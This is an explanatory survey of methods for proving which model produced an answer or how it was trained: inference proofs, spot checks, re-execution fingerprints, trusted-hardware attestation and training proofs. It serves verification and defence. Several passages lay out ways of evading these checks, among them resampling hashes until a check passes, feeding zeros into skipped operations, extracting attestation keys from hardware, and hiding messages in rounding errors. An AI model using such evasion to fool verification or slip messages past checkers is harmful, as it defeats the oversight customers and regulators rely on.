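A machine-checked theorem also depends on its assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation notes that the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs, rest on four axioms that Lean accepts without proof, and that any statement would become provable if one of them contradicted the rest. Dalal, who used Anthropic's model Claude to write VEIL's main theorems in Lean, considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review. Song labels every technical claim as checked in Lean, proved on paper,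 assumed, measured, estimated or still open, so readers can at least see what supports each one. If a soundness theorem uses the random-oracle model, checking it in Lean doesn't rule out an attack like that of Khovratovich and colleagues.

The theorem may also cover a weaker statement than the customer expects. According to Solberg, a reply that the provider cuts short still passes FlashProve's check, because the statement has no rule about where a reply must end. Sable's statement includes such a rule.

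## Proving which model produced an answer

A provider that sells answers from a large model can save money in ways its customers can't see. Song lists several: sending requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, rounding the weights more coarsely than advertised, skipping layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, shortening the model's reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text. An inference proof links a reply to weights the provider has committed to, and in late 2026 a provider can make one for a large model in minutes. Systems differ in how much of the reply the proof covers.

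### One request, step by step

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. The following description of a request uses figures reported by Help Net Security.

1. The provider commits to the weights of the integer model. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and each customer downloads a commitment of 6.5 MB.
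2. The customer sends a prompt and receives a reply.
3. The provider runs the prover on the prompt and the reply and sends the customer a proof of about 19 MB.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics chip.

The prompt and reply together can have up to 1,024 tokens, or about four kilobytes of English text, so the proof is several thousand times as large as the conversation it certifies. A service with a million such requests a day would have to send 19 terabytes of proofs. The size hardly matters to a customer who only occasionally wants a proof.

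A valid proof shows that the reply fits the weights in the commitment, but the customer can't see which weights those are. A provider could commit to a small model, label it as the large one, and still produce valid proofs. Customers therefore need to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, as Ticong points out.

If the weights are public and the commitment is plain, like Sable's, anyone can recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, an auditor could vouch for them. The auditor would test the model through the ordinary service, require a proof with each test answer, and publish the results with the commitment. Customers who check their own proofs against the same commitment then know they are getting the model the auditor tested. This kind of audit is one of four uses that Anthropic suggests, according to Infobae. The others are detecting a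 compromised server, showing that a particular model carried out a security review, and supporting regulators who allow only approved models.

Proofs have some value even without an auditor. If the commitment hasn't changed since last month, the model behind the proven replies hasn't changed either. Two customers who hold the same commitment can also tell that the provider isn't giving one of them a worse model for those replies.

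### What a valid proof covers

Sable proves the more complete statement, which covers the weights, the prompt, every token of the reply, and the rules for choosing tokens and stopping. The customer's own software has to split the prompt into tokens, and it needs the whole sequence the model read, including any instructions the provider placed before the prompt. Solberg has the verifier reject a proof that hides the beginning of this sequence, because such a proof would establish a different statement.

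This is awkward for commercial services, many of which keep such instructions secret, and for models that reason at length before they answer. Because the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning is part of the sequence, and the customer would have to see all of it. Song's design is meant to keep both the instructions and the reasoning hidden by committing to them, but this means checking only a sample of the computation.

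Even in Sable, random sampling gives the provider some influence over which reply the customer gets. The seed depends partly on a number from the customer, but the provider could claim a fault and refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that produces a reply the provider likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or send the number only under a commitment that obliges the provider to answer. The problem disappears if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and the provider can then harmlessly reuse an old proof for a repeated prompt.

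FlashProve covers less. According to Solberg, a proof by default checks only one token, the one the integer model ranks highest after the text in the window. Everything before that token is input, and the proof doesn't show where it came from. Suppose a cheap model writes a 300-word reply, and the committed model would have ended the same text with the same full stop. A proof for the full stop would be valid, even though the committed model produced none of the words.

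An optional policy checks every token of a reply. The same pass over the text yields the scores at all positions, and Ticong reports that the researchers measured no difference in speed. But this policy accepts tokens other than the highest-scoring one, within limits that somebody has to set, so a reply that passes may have been written in some other way. A smaller model from the same family probably writes a lot of text that the larger one also finds likely, so loose limits could let through the substitution that worries the customer. A customer needs to know how often replies from plausible substitutes pass before relying on such a proof. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling under either policy.

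An inference proof doesn't show whether the reply is true. If the model used a web search, the results are inputs to the computation, so the proof is just as valid for a forged web page as for a real one. The proof also doesn't show whether the provider kept a copy of the prompt.

### From fifteen minutes to a hundred tokens per second

ZKML (2024) compiled neural networks into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM (2024) was the first system discussed here designed for language models with billions of weights. It used sumcheck for the matrix products, a lookup argument for most other steps and a special protocol for attention. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took roughly 15 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 input tokens, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), or a little more than two tokens per second. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2,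 *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a proving time of 388 seconds. The proof was only 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to check.

In 2025, zkGPT generated a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a preprint from the same year that reports 150 seconds per token on one processor core for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a far larger model. The preprint doesn't describe its experimental set-up, so the figure is hard to compare with other results.

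DeepProve, which Lagrange Labs built to certify whole replies, became open source in June 2026, with benchmarks for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (nikkolasg, 2026, *DeepProve is open source*). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a leading prover for whole sequences handles 86 to 174 tokens per minute on a single machine, or less than three per second. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described proofs of inference as thousands of times slower than inference itself.

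Much faster provers appeared within months. The company Attestable announced its prover and $20 million of funding on 11 August, and FlashProve and Sable followed before the end of the year. The table compares all three with VerInf, an earlier system that Anthropic cites for comparison. The figures come from Solberg, Help Net Security, Infobae and noze, except the speeds for single jobs, which are calculated from the job sizes and times.

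| System | Model | Job | Tokens per second | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 220 seconds | about 110 | yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | texts of up to 16,000 tokens | 53 to 77 | no |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 44 | yes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 0.02 | unclear |

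On the same model, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf. FlashProve and Sable are closer in speed than the sizes of their models suggest. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its weights. Solberg finds that the two provers take about the same time per token and per weight used, even though only FlashProve hides the weights. On a smaller mixture of experts, Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve by the same measure, but FlashProve works only on mixtures of experts.

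The Attestable figures deserve the least weight. The company calls them alpha results, and without the code, outsiders cannot repeat the timing or, more importantly, check for flaws that would let a false proof pass. FlashProve's code is public, but according to Ticong, its repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* found no announced plans to use it in Anthropic's products.

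Part of the gain in speed comes from methods that make proofs larger. zkLLM's proofs are short because its commitment scheme uses very large numbers. FlashProve and Sable use smaller numbers and hash functions, which suit graphics chips better, but a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, more than 700 times the size of zkLLM's proof for Llama 2. Solberg hopes to shrink it by proving that a verifier accepted it, but has built only the first parts of that system.

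### What the overhead means for a provider

Proving with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as reading the prompt, which is one part of serving a request. At that rate, a provider with 100 GPUs busy reading prompts would need at least 7,200 more to prove every request.

A model writes a reply one token at a time, which is slower than reading a prompt, but a prover can treat the finished reply like a prompt. The overhead is therefore smaller for long replies than for a long document with a one-line answer, where proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as serving. Solberg's serving software wrote about 430 tokens per second for 32 customers at once, and the prover handles 44 tokens per second on the same type of chip, so proving the written part of a conversation takes roughly ten times as long as serving it.

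Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. A law firm that wants certainty about one important memo can easily afford this, but the provider of a free chatbot can't unless it proves only a small share of the replies.

### Throughput and delay

FlashProve reaches a speed of 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together. The batch contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 220 seconds, so each customer waits almost four minutes for a proof, although 1,024 tokens at that speed would take less than ten seconds. More graphics chips would let the provider prove more batches at once, but each batch would take just as long. To cut the delay, several machines have to share the work on one proof, as DeepProve allows.

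Sable shows the same trade-off in a small experiment. One sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, and four such sequences together take 253. Batching raises throughput by almost half, from 44 to 65 tokens per second, but makes everyone wait nearly three times as long. Checking a batched proof in Sable also requires all four prompts and replies, so the provider can't batch different customers' requests without showing each customer the others' text.

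For many purposes the delay is harmless. The prover needs only the stored prompt and reply, so a provider could make the proofs at night, when its chips are idle. A customer in a billing dispute can wait until morning. The delay matters more for an AI agent that acts on each reply before requesting the next. If the agent made 50 requests and waited 220 seconds for each proof, the waits would add up to about three hours. If it didn't wait, it would detect a substitution only after acting on the wrong model's reply.

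Agents also work with long texts, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most of what they do, along with many ordinary conversations. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a single text of that length takes 398 seconds, compared with 253 for the same number of tokens in four separate pieces, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Extrapolating from these timings, a proof for 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours on one chip. The chip would run out of memory before reaching that length, since the 16,384-token proof already uses 72 of its 96 GiB.

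### Ordinary replies don't fit the integer model

In a test of 192 ordinary replies, none fully matched FlashProve's integer model. The researchers only scored the replies and didn't run the prover on them, but the result isn't surprising. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. If each token in a 100-token reply independently has a 6.8 per cent chance of differing, the chance of a complete match is below one in a thousand. Models are usually more certain about text they write themselves, so differences may be less frequent in replies. But even if the chance per token were only one in 50, a 200-token reply would fully match less than 2 per cent of the time.

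A mismatch therefore isn't evidence of cheating. A provider that wants exact proofs for whole replies has to write them with the integer model, as Sable does. This doesn't slow writing much. For a single customer, Solberg's software wrote 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than a standard 8-bit version of the same model, and for 32 customers at once it reached 79 per cent of that version's speed. It was much slower than the 8-bit version at reading prompts.

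The loss of quality is a bigger problem. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3 per cent higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the original, compared with 0.7 per cent for the standard 8-bit version. Sable's version and the original rank the same token first at 86.3 per cent of positions. About a third of the gap comes from rounding the queries and keys in attention to 8 bits. Keeping them more precise would lengthen the proving time by an estimated 30 to 68 per cent.

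Test scores fall less than these figures might suggest. On two newer Qwen3 models, the integer versions lost at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg found that Qwen3-32B did worse on the mathematics mostly because rounding alone had changed its style. The integer version opened 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step working, compared with 92 for the original, and answers in that style were wrong more often. If rounding can change how a model sets out its answers, an auditor shouldn't assume that the original's safety results hold for the integer version, and should test the version that customers get. FlashProve's developers measured how often the two versions' first choices differ but ran no such tests of ability.

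Solberg also searched for inputs that leave an honest provider unable to produce a proof because an intermediate value is out of range. The search found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause this failure. Someone who knows the weights could search more effectively, and a provider could use the resulting failure as an excuse for not proving a reply. Customers can check this excuse by running the model themselves, but only if the weights are public.

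### What repeated proofs give away

Solberg's figure of about 19,000 proofs, after which Sable's weights leak, comes from a short calculation. A column of 2²³ weights becomes a list of 2²⁴ numbers, and any half of the list is enough to reconstruct the column. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four numbers out of 2²² groups. After T proofs, somebody who has collected them all expects to hold a fraction

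1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

of the list. This reaches one half at T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000. A single graphics chip can make that many short proofs in three weeks, and customers could pool theirs.

FlashProve prevents the leak by mixing random numbers into the committed data, but these can mask only a limited number of openings. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider must repeat the 39-minute set-up. One chip running continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, while a large provider with a thousand chips would take less than two days.

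Repeating the process takes few resources, but it produces a new commitment, and customers can't tell whether it contains the same model as the old one. Either the party that vouched for the first commitment has to vouch again, every other day in this example, or the provider has to prove that both commitments contain the same weights. Otherwise the provider could swap the model at each renewal. Song proposes a commitment that never needs replacing, which would remove the problem.

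Zero knowledge also protects less than a provider might hope. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and customers can still learn a lot about the model from its replies, as they can without any proofs. The time the prover takes isn't hidden either, and it could also reveal something about the weights. Under Song's requirements for a production system, neither the size of a proof nor the moment it arrives may depend on anything secret. A provider could meet the timing requirement by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule, late enough for the slowest one to be ready, but customers would then wait even longer.

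## Spot checks, repeated runs and trusted hardware

Full proofs take a lot of computation because they cover every step of the original one. A provider that cheats to save money has to skip many steps, so a verifier who checks a few at random will probably notice. The verifier can also ask someone with a copy of the model to repeat the computation, or rely on a chip that reports which program it is running. These methods can take far less computation than a full proof, but the verifier has to trust something extra, such as the chip, or hold something extra, such as a copy of the model.

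### Checking a random sample

In a spot check, the provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation before it knows which steps the verifier will check. The verifier then picks some steps at random, the provider opens the committed inputs and outputs of those steps, and the verifier recomputes the outputs from the inputs.

Suppose a share s of the steps is wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − s, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The verifier therefore catches the provider with probability

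1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the steps are wrong, 50 random checks will catch at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. The total number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so 50 checks work as well for a trillion steps as for a million. If only one step in a thousand is wrong, however, 50 checks succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 checks raise this to 96 per cent. If only one step in a billion is wrong, any practical number of checks will almost certainly miss it, and one wrong step can be enough to change a word in the reply. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a provider that cuts costs than one that wants to alter a particular answer.

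*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies this idea to neural networks. Checking isolated values worked badly because different models often compute similar values in their early layers, so the verifier checks a path from the output back to the input. It picks a random value in the output and recomputes it from the committed weights and all the values that feed into it. It then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check one layer back, until it reaches the input, which the customer knows.

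On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the intermediate values. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference on the same model and machine, more than 60,000 times as long. The test covered 192 tables of 64 by 4,096 numbers, and longer texts would take more time. The customer receives about 3.4 MB and checks it in 12 milliseconds.

The guarantee is much weaker than zkLLM's. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's values. On 25 texts, the researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which has similar weights. The values differed in every block of layers, by about 0.013 on average in the first and 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge values by numerical optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million sampled paths came close to passing.

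A forger who confines the error to one value in a layer of 4,096 is harder to catch, because a single path finds the error with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096. Catching this forger 99 per cent of the time would take almost 19,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they would total about 64 GB, several times the size of the model. Each check also gives away part of the model, because the provider reveals the sampled weights.

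Even a small chance of detection can deter a provider from cheating if it would have to pay a penalty when caught. If cheating saves one cent per reply and a check catches it once in 4,096 replies, any penalty above $41 makes cheating unprofitable. This assumes the provider cares mainly about money and someone can enforce the penalty.

### Sampling without revealing the weights

FlashProve-Next, which the independent researcher Song released in November 2026, combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider computes replies in ordinary floating-point arithmetic while the software records intermediate values. Afterwards, a separate program commits to the record, and a hash of the commitment and the reply determines which operations to check. Operations that require more computation are more likely to be sampled. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that each sampled operation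 is within its rounding tolerance.

By default, the guarantee applies only if wrong operations make up at least half of the compute or at least half of the tokens are wrong. A provider can therefore skip just under half of the work on every reply and stay within the limit. Any one sample of 105 operations would almost certainly include some of the skipped ones, but because a hash picks the sample, the provider can keep trying in private, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof, until it gets a sample without errors. If a tenth of the operations are wrong, a sample misses all of them about once in 64,000 attempts, and a computer can make that many quickly.

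Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the operations are wrong, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance of any success is at most 2⁻⁴¹. Achieving the same bound when only a tenth of the operations are wrong would require 6.6 times as many samples and lengthen the proving time roughly in proportion. If an outsider supplies a random number after the provider has fixed its record, Song assumes far fewer attempts and needs about half as many samples.

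The prover draws separate samples from the processing of the prompt, the computation behind the reply, and the choice of tokens. Without this separation, a provider could generate the whole reply to a long prompt with a model that needs less computation and stay far below the limit. With 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 reply tokens, for example, the reply accounts for about 5 per cent of the computation.

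Song defends the high limit by arguing that realistic cheating affects most of the computation. Sending a request to a smaller model makes almost every operation wrong, and mixing two models within a reply requires keeping both in memory. But a provider that knows the checks can design its shortcuts around them. In one experiment, Song skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped operations. These operations passed because any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero. Only 0.011 per cent of the computation counted as wrong, although the provider saved 38 per cent. Song's fix also counts an operation as wrong if an operation up to three levels below it is wrong, which raised the share counted as wrong to 98.7 per cent.

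A provider can still use a related trick, replacing the model's internal record of earlier text with zeros above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70 per cent of the work of processing the prompt in an 80-layer model, with only about 4 per cent of the computation counted as wrong. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the replies. Song excludes it as an exotic attack that exists only to satisfy the checks, but a customer who distrusts the provider enough to want proofs may still worry about it.

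FlashProve-Next is also still slow. With an outside random number and 153 samples, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights, took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1 per cent of replies. By the same detection formula, if the provider cheats on 5 per cent of its replies and an auditor demands proofs for 100 random ones, the auditor selects at least one bad reply with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The provider must commit to all the replies before it learns which ones to prove.

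Honest providers may also have to use a stricter setting in PyTorch, a widely used software library. With the default settings, some matrix products in prompt processing exceeded the permitted rounding error by a factor of up to 31 on this model. The stricter setting, together with more precise scores for the next token, reduced serving speed by 1 to 3 per cent. Recording the intermediate values reduced serving speed by another 1 to 13 per cent in tests on a model with 4 billion weights. Song also hasn't finished the argument that the faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge, so a provider with valuable weights has reason to wait.

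### Running the model again

A checker who holds the weights can repeat the computation. Like a prover, the checker only needs to run the model once over the finished text, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds a fingerprint that makes the comparison more informative. For every 32 tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest numbers from the model's final internal state. The checker computes its own largest numbers and tests whether they agree within set tolerances. The method uses large numbers because rounding hardly changes them, whereas a small number may be left over from two large ones nearly cancelling, and so be mostly rounding error. The provider encodes the numbers as a polynomial that gives the right value at each position, so it doesn't have to store the positions. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared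 with about 262,000 for the full internal state.

With 2,000 prompts, the check accepted every reply from the right model and none from three other models. It also rejected replies written under a hidden instruction, such as to praise tacos, and replies computed in 16-bit arithmetic instead of the expected 32-bit. These perfect results warrant some caution because the researchers set the tolerances after seeing the errors in their own experiments. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit inference was already small.

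The fingerprint also leaves a gap like the one in FlashProve's default policy. A provider can generate the reply with a smaller model, then run the large model over it once to produce a genuine fingerprint. Re-execution with a fixed seed addresses this. If the provider and the checker use the same random numbers to choose tokens, the checker can work out which token the large model should have produced at each position. Text from a smaller model will differ from those tokens too often to pass.

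Song cites results for two other methods. DiFR, which uses shared seeds or compressed internal values, separated 4-bit models from the original with a score above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. SVIP, which trains an additional model to recognise the right internal values, missed fewer than 5 per cent of substitutions and raised false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of honest cases. At a rate near that limit, an honest provider would face almost 30,000 false alarms in a million replies, so a single alarm isn't enough to prove that a provider substituted a model.

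All these tolerances exist because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different machines. For small models, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reports a wide gap between this noise and real changes. The researchers added up the differences between two runs' scores for all possible next tokens. Honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9, while a model given one extra training step differed from the original by at least 471. They used texts of only three tokens, though, and Ong and colleagues found that errors grow moderately as replies get longer.

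The researchers use this gap to let customers who don't have the model's weights check a provider. The customer hides a few test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compares the resulting scores with reference values. A trusted party must compute those values beforehand, and the method assumes the model is public. It also often misses small omissions. With three test tokens among 100 ordinary ones, a provider that skips one token at random passes about 97 per cent of the time.

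Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that checkers often don't need tolerances. In tests with unmodified serving software, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Otherwise, a checker can reproduce the numbers exactly if the provider records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together at each step.

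The checker doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in a 4,000-token test of one attention block from a model with 4 billion weights. The program doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, the design of most leading models. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many when also imitating the chips' rounding.

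Exact checks require every bit to match, so they also prevent a provider, or an intruder on its servers, from encoding a secret message in small deviations that a tolerant checker would accept as rounding errors.

For a closed model, the customer still has to trust a checker who holds the weights, and the provider has to trust that checker not to leak them. If several companies offer the same open model, the customer can ask two of them. If the results differ, a binary search through the two companies' records of the computation finds the first step where they disagree, and the customer recomputes only that step. For a billion steps, the search takes about 30 rounds. At least one of the companies has to be honest, and both have to round in the same way. Song reports that ensuring identical rounding in Verde, a system of this kind, slows inference on a single chip by 58 to 98 per cent.

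### Chips that report what they run

With trusted hardware, a verifier checks the program instead of the computation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines such a design, which the company developed with Pattern Labs to protect its model weights and customers' data.

1. Measurement: while a server starts, a security chip hashes each stage of the process and combines the results into one value. Any change to the software changes this value.
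2. Attestation: the chip reports the value in a form that others can verify, normally by signing it with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. Key release: a separate keyserver compares the value with that of the approved software. If they match, it sends the keys that decrypt the weights and the prompts.

Two servers handle decrypted prompts. The first turns each request into tokens and encrypts it again before passing it on. The second runs the model, and only a small program on it, the loader, can read the decrypted data. The loader passes the data to the AI chips and encrypts the results before they leave. Most of this server's software runs outside the protected area, so engineers can change it often without endangering the secrets. The loader accepts only programs signed by an internal server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

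Anthropic designed this system for secrecy and presented it as early research. To show which model produced a reply, the protected program would also have to hash the weights it loads and sign each reply. An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is free of errors or back doors, so somebody the customer trusts has to inspect the code. Whoever runs the keyserver decides which programs to approve, and Anthropic is considering independent keyservers controlled by others.

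*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to test models. The developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the test questions into the same protected environment, so neither sees what the other supplied. The attestation links the score to the model, the questions and the scoring program. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. The researchers built a prototype and used it to run common tests on Llama 3.1.

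The main advantage of trusted hardware is its low overhead. According to Song, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip reduces throughput by 2.9 per cent when the chip serves 64 requests at once, and by 15.4 per cent when it serves one. A provider could therefore attest every reply, which is infeasible with current proofs. The method also works with ordinary floating-point models and random sampling, without requiring an integer version of the model or a tolerance.

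Trusted hardware requires everyone to trust the chip maker. If the maker's signing keys leak, or the chip's built-in software has a flaw, an attacker may be able to produce valid reports for programs that never ran. Anthropic notes that not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection, and that methods for sharing encrypted memory with them aren't well established. Until they are, the company relies on its data-centre providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

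Physical security is the weakest point. In autumn 2025, university researchers published several attacks on the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors, including WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The researchers placed inexpensive devices between a processor and its memory and, in some cases, recovered the keys that sign attestations. Somebody with such a key can forge a report for a program that isn't running. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. That is reasonable if the customer mainly fears other tenants of a data centre or intruders on the network, but a provider that wants to deceive its customers may own the machines and be able to open them. Attestation from a provider's own building therefore depends on locks, cameras or inspectors to keep the provider's staff away from the hardware.

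The table compares these kinds of evidence with a full proof.

| Evidence | What the verifier must trust or hold | Cost | Secrecy of the weights | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (FlashProve) | The cryptography, and whoever vouches for the commitment | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for reading the prompt | Hidden | Anyone |
| Spot check with opened values | The commitment to the right model, and the provider's inability to forge intermediate values | Milliseconds and about 3.4 MB per reply | Each check reveals some weights | The customer who chooses the sample |
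| FlashProve-Next | The cryptography and the commitment, with up to half of the work outside the guarantee | About 103 times the time for generating the reply, on a small model | Meant to be hidden, but the argument is incomplete | Anyone |
| Fingerprint or repeated run | A checker with the weights, and the provider's records | Little for the provider, one pass over the text for the checker | Visible to the checker | Whoever holds the weights |
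| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, the approved program and the physical security of the machine | About 3 to 15 per cent of throughput | Hidden unless the hardware fails | Anyone who can verify the chip's signature |

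## Proving how a model was trained

An inference proof starts from existing weights and is valid however they were produced, but some disputes are about where the weights came from. The hospital may suspect that the developer trained a model on its records without paying for them. Regulators may care how much computing the training took. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that the regulator has only the developer's own count.

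A proof of training has a longer statement than a proof of inference. The statement is that a specified procedure, run for a specified number of steps from the committed initial weights on the committed dataset, gives the committed final weights. The witness contains the dataset, the weights after every step and all the intermediate values. The statement also has to fix the random choices, such as the order of the examples. Otherwise the developer could try many orders and keep the one that gives the result it wants.

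The training procedure itself usually stays public. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, the verifier has to know which computation to check, but developers often treat their training methods as trade secrets.

### What one training step adds

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. For the input 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 7, so the error is −1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, is the error times the input, or −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3. An inference proof would cover only 2 × 3 = 6. A training proof also has to cover the gradient and the new weight, and the proof for the next step has to start from 2.3.

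In a neural network, the forward pass computes products of the form Y = XW, where X holds a layer's inputs and W its weights. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first. At each product it receives G, the gradient for Y, and computes two more products: GWᵀ, which it passes to the preceding layer, and XᵀG, the gradient for the weights. (The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped.) Sumcheck handles these products like any others, and lookups handle the derivatives of the activation function and softmax. The backward pass reuses values from the forward pass, so the proof has to show that both used the same ones.

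The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, adds further work for the prover. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight. Adam, a common choice for large models, keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other, so the prover must track three numbers per weight instead of one.

Finally, each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced. To prove replies, a provider can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment, but ordinary training changes all the weights at every step. In tests by Liao, Wang and colleagues in *VeriLoRA* (2026), committing to a model with 13 billion weights took 554 seconds.

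Each training step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to what the prover must prove, so the work grows with the length of the run. Liang and colleagues leave training out of zkLLMPoT for this reason. Some systems keep the final proof short by having each new proof show that the previous proof was valid and that one more correct step followed. The verifier then doesn't have to check thousands of proofs, but the prover still has to process every step.

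### From logistic regression to fine-tuning

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published an early practical system for logistic regression, a simple method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by weighting a list of numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the system took 72 seconds and produced a 350 MB proof for one pass over 262,144 examples with 1,024 numbers each.

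*zkDL* (2023) extended proofs to deep networks. It gives exact proofs of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and of the corresponding backward step. Liao and colleagues report that it proves one "epoch" in under a minute for image-recognition networks with tens of millions of weights. An epoch normally means a full pass over the dataset, but they also use the word for a single small batch, which seems the likelier meaning here.

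Kaizen (2024) chains its proofs together in the way described above, so the proof stays below 2 MB. Liang and colleagues put its proving time at about 15 minutes per training step for a simplified version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

VeriLoRA handles much larger models by proving fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. It uses LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune with less computation. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged, adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, and trains only B and A. For a W with 5,120 rows and columns and a width of 8 for the narrow matrices, this leaves 81,920 numbers to train instead of 26 million. Because the original weights don't change, the prover can reuse one commitment to them throughout. Liao and colleagues trained only the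 matrices that produce the values in attention, and used the simple subtraction rule.

For a model with 13 billion weights, VeriLoRA took 249 seconds to prove one training step on a single example, and the verifier took less than 4 seconds to check the proof. Almost all the proving time went into the forward and backward passes. Liao and colleagues describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than training, but their times for a model with 3 billion weights, 122 seconds to prove and 0.89 seconds to train, differ by a factor of about 140.

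| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | One pass over 262,144 examples | 72 seconds, including training |
| zkDL | Image networks, tens of millions of weights | Probably one batch | Under a minute |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights | One step | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, 13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 249 seconds |
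| VFT | Size not reported | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four chips |

The last row comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which also includes new measurements of VeriLoRA. With 2,048 tokens and a 13-billion-weight model, a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics chip has. Proving that the computation used the committed original weights took about 12 seconds at any text length, but the time to do the same for the intermediate values rose from about 7 seconds at 64 tokens to 68 seconds at 2,048.

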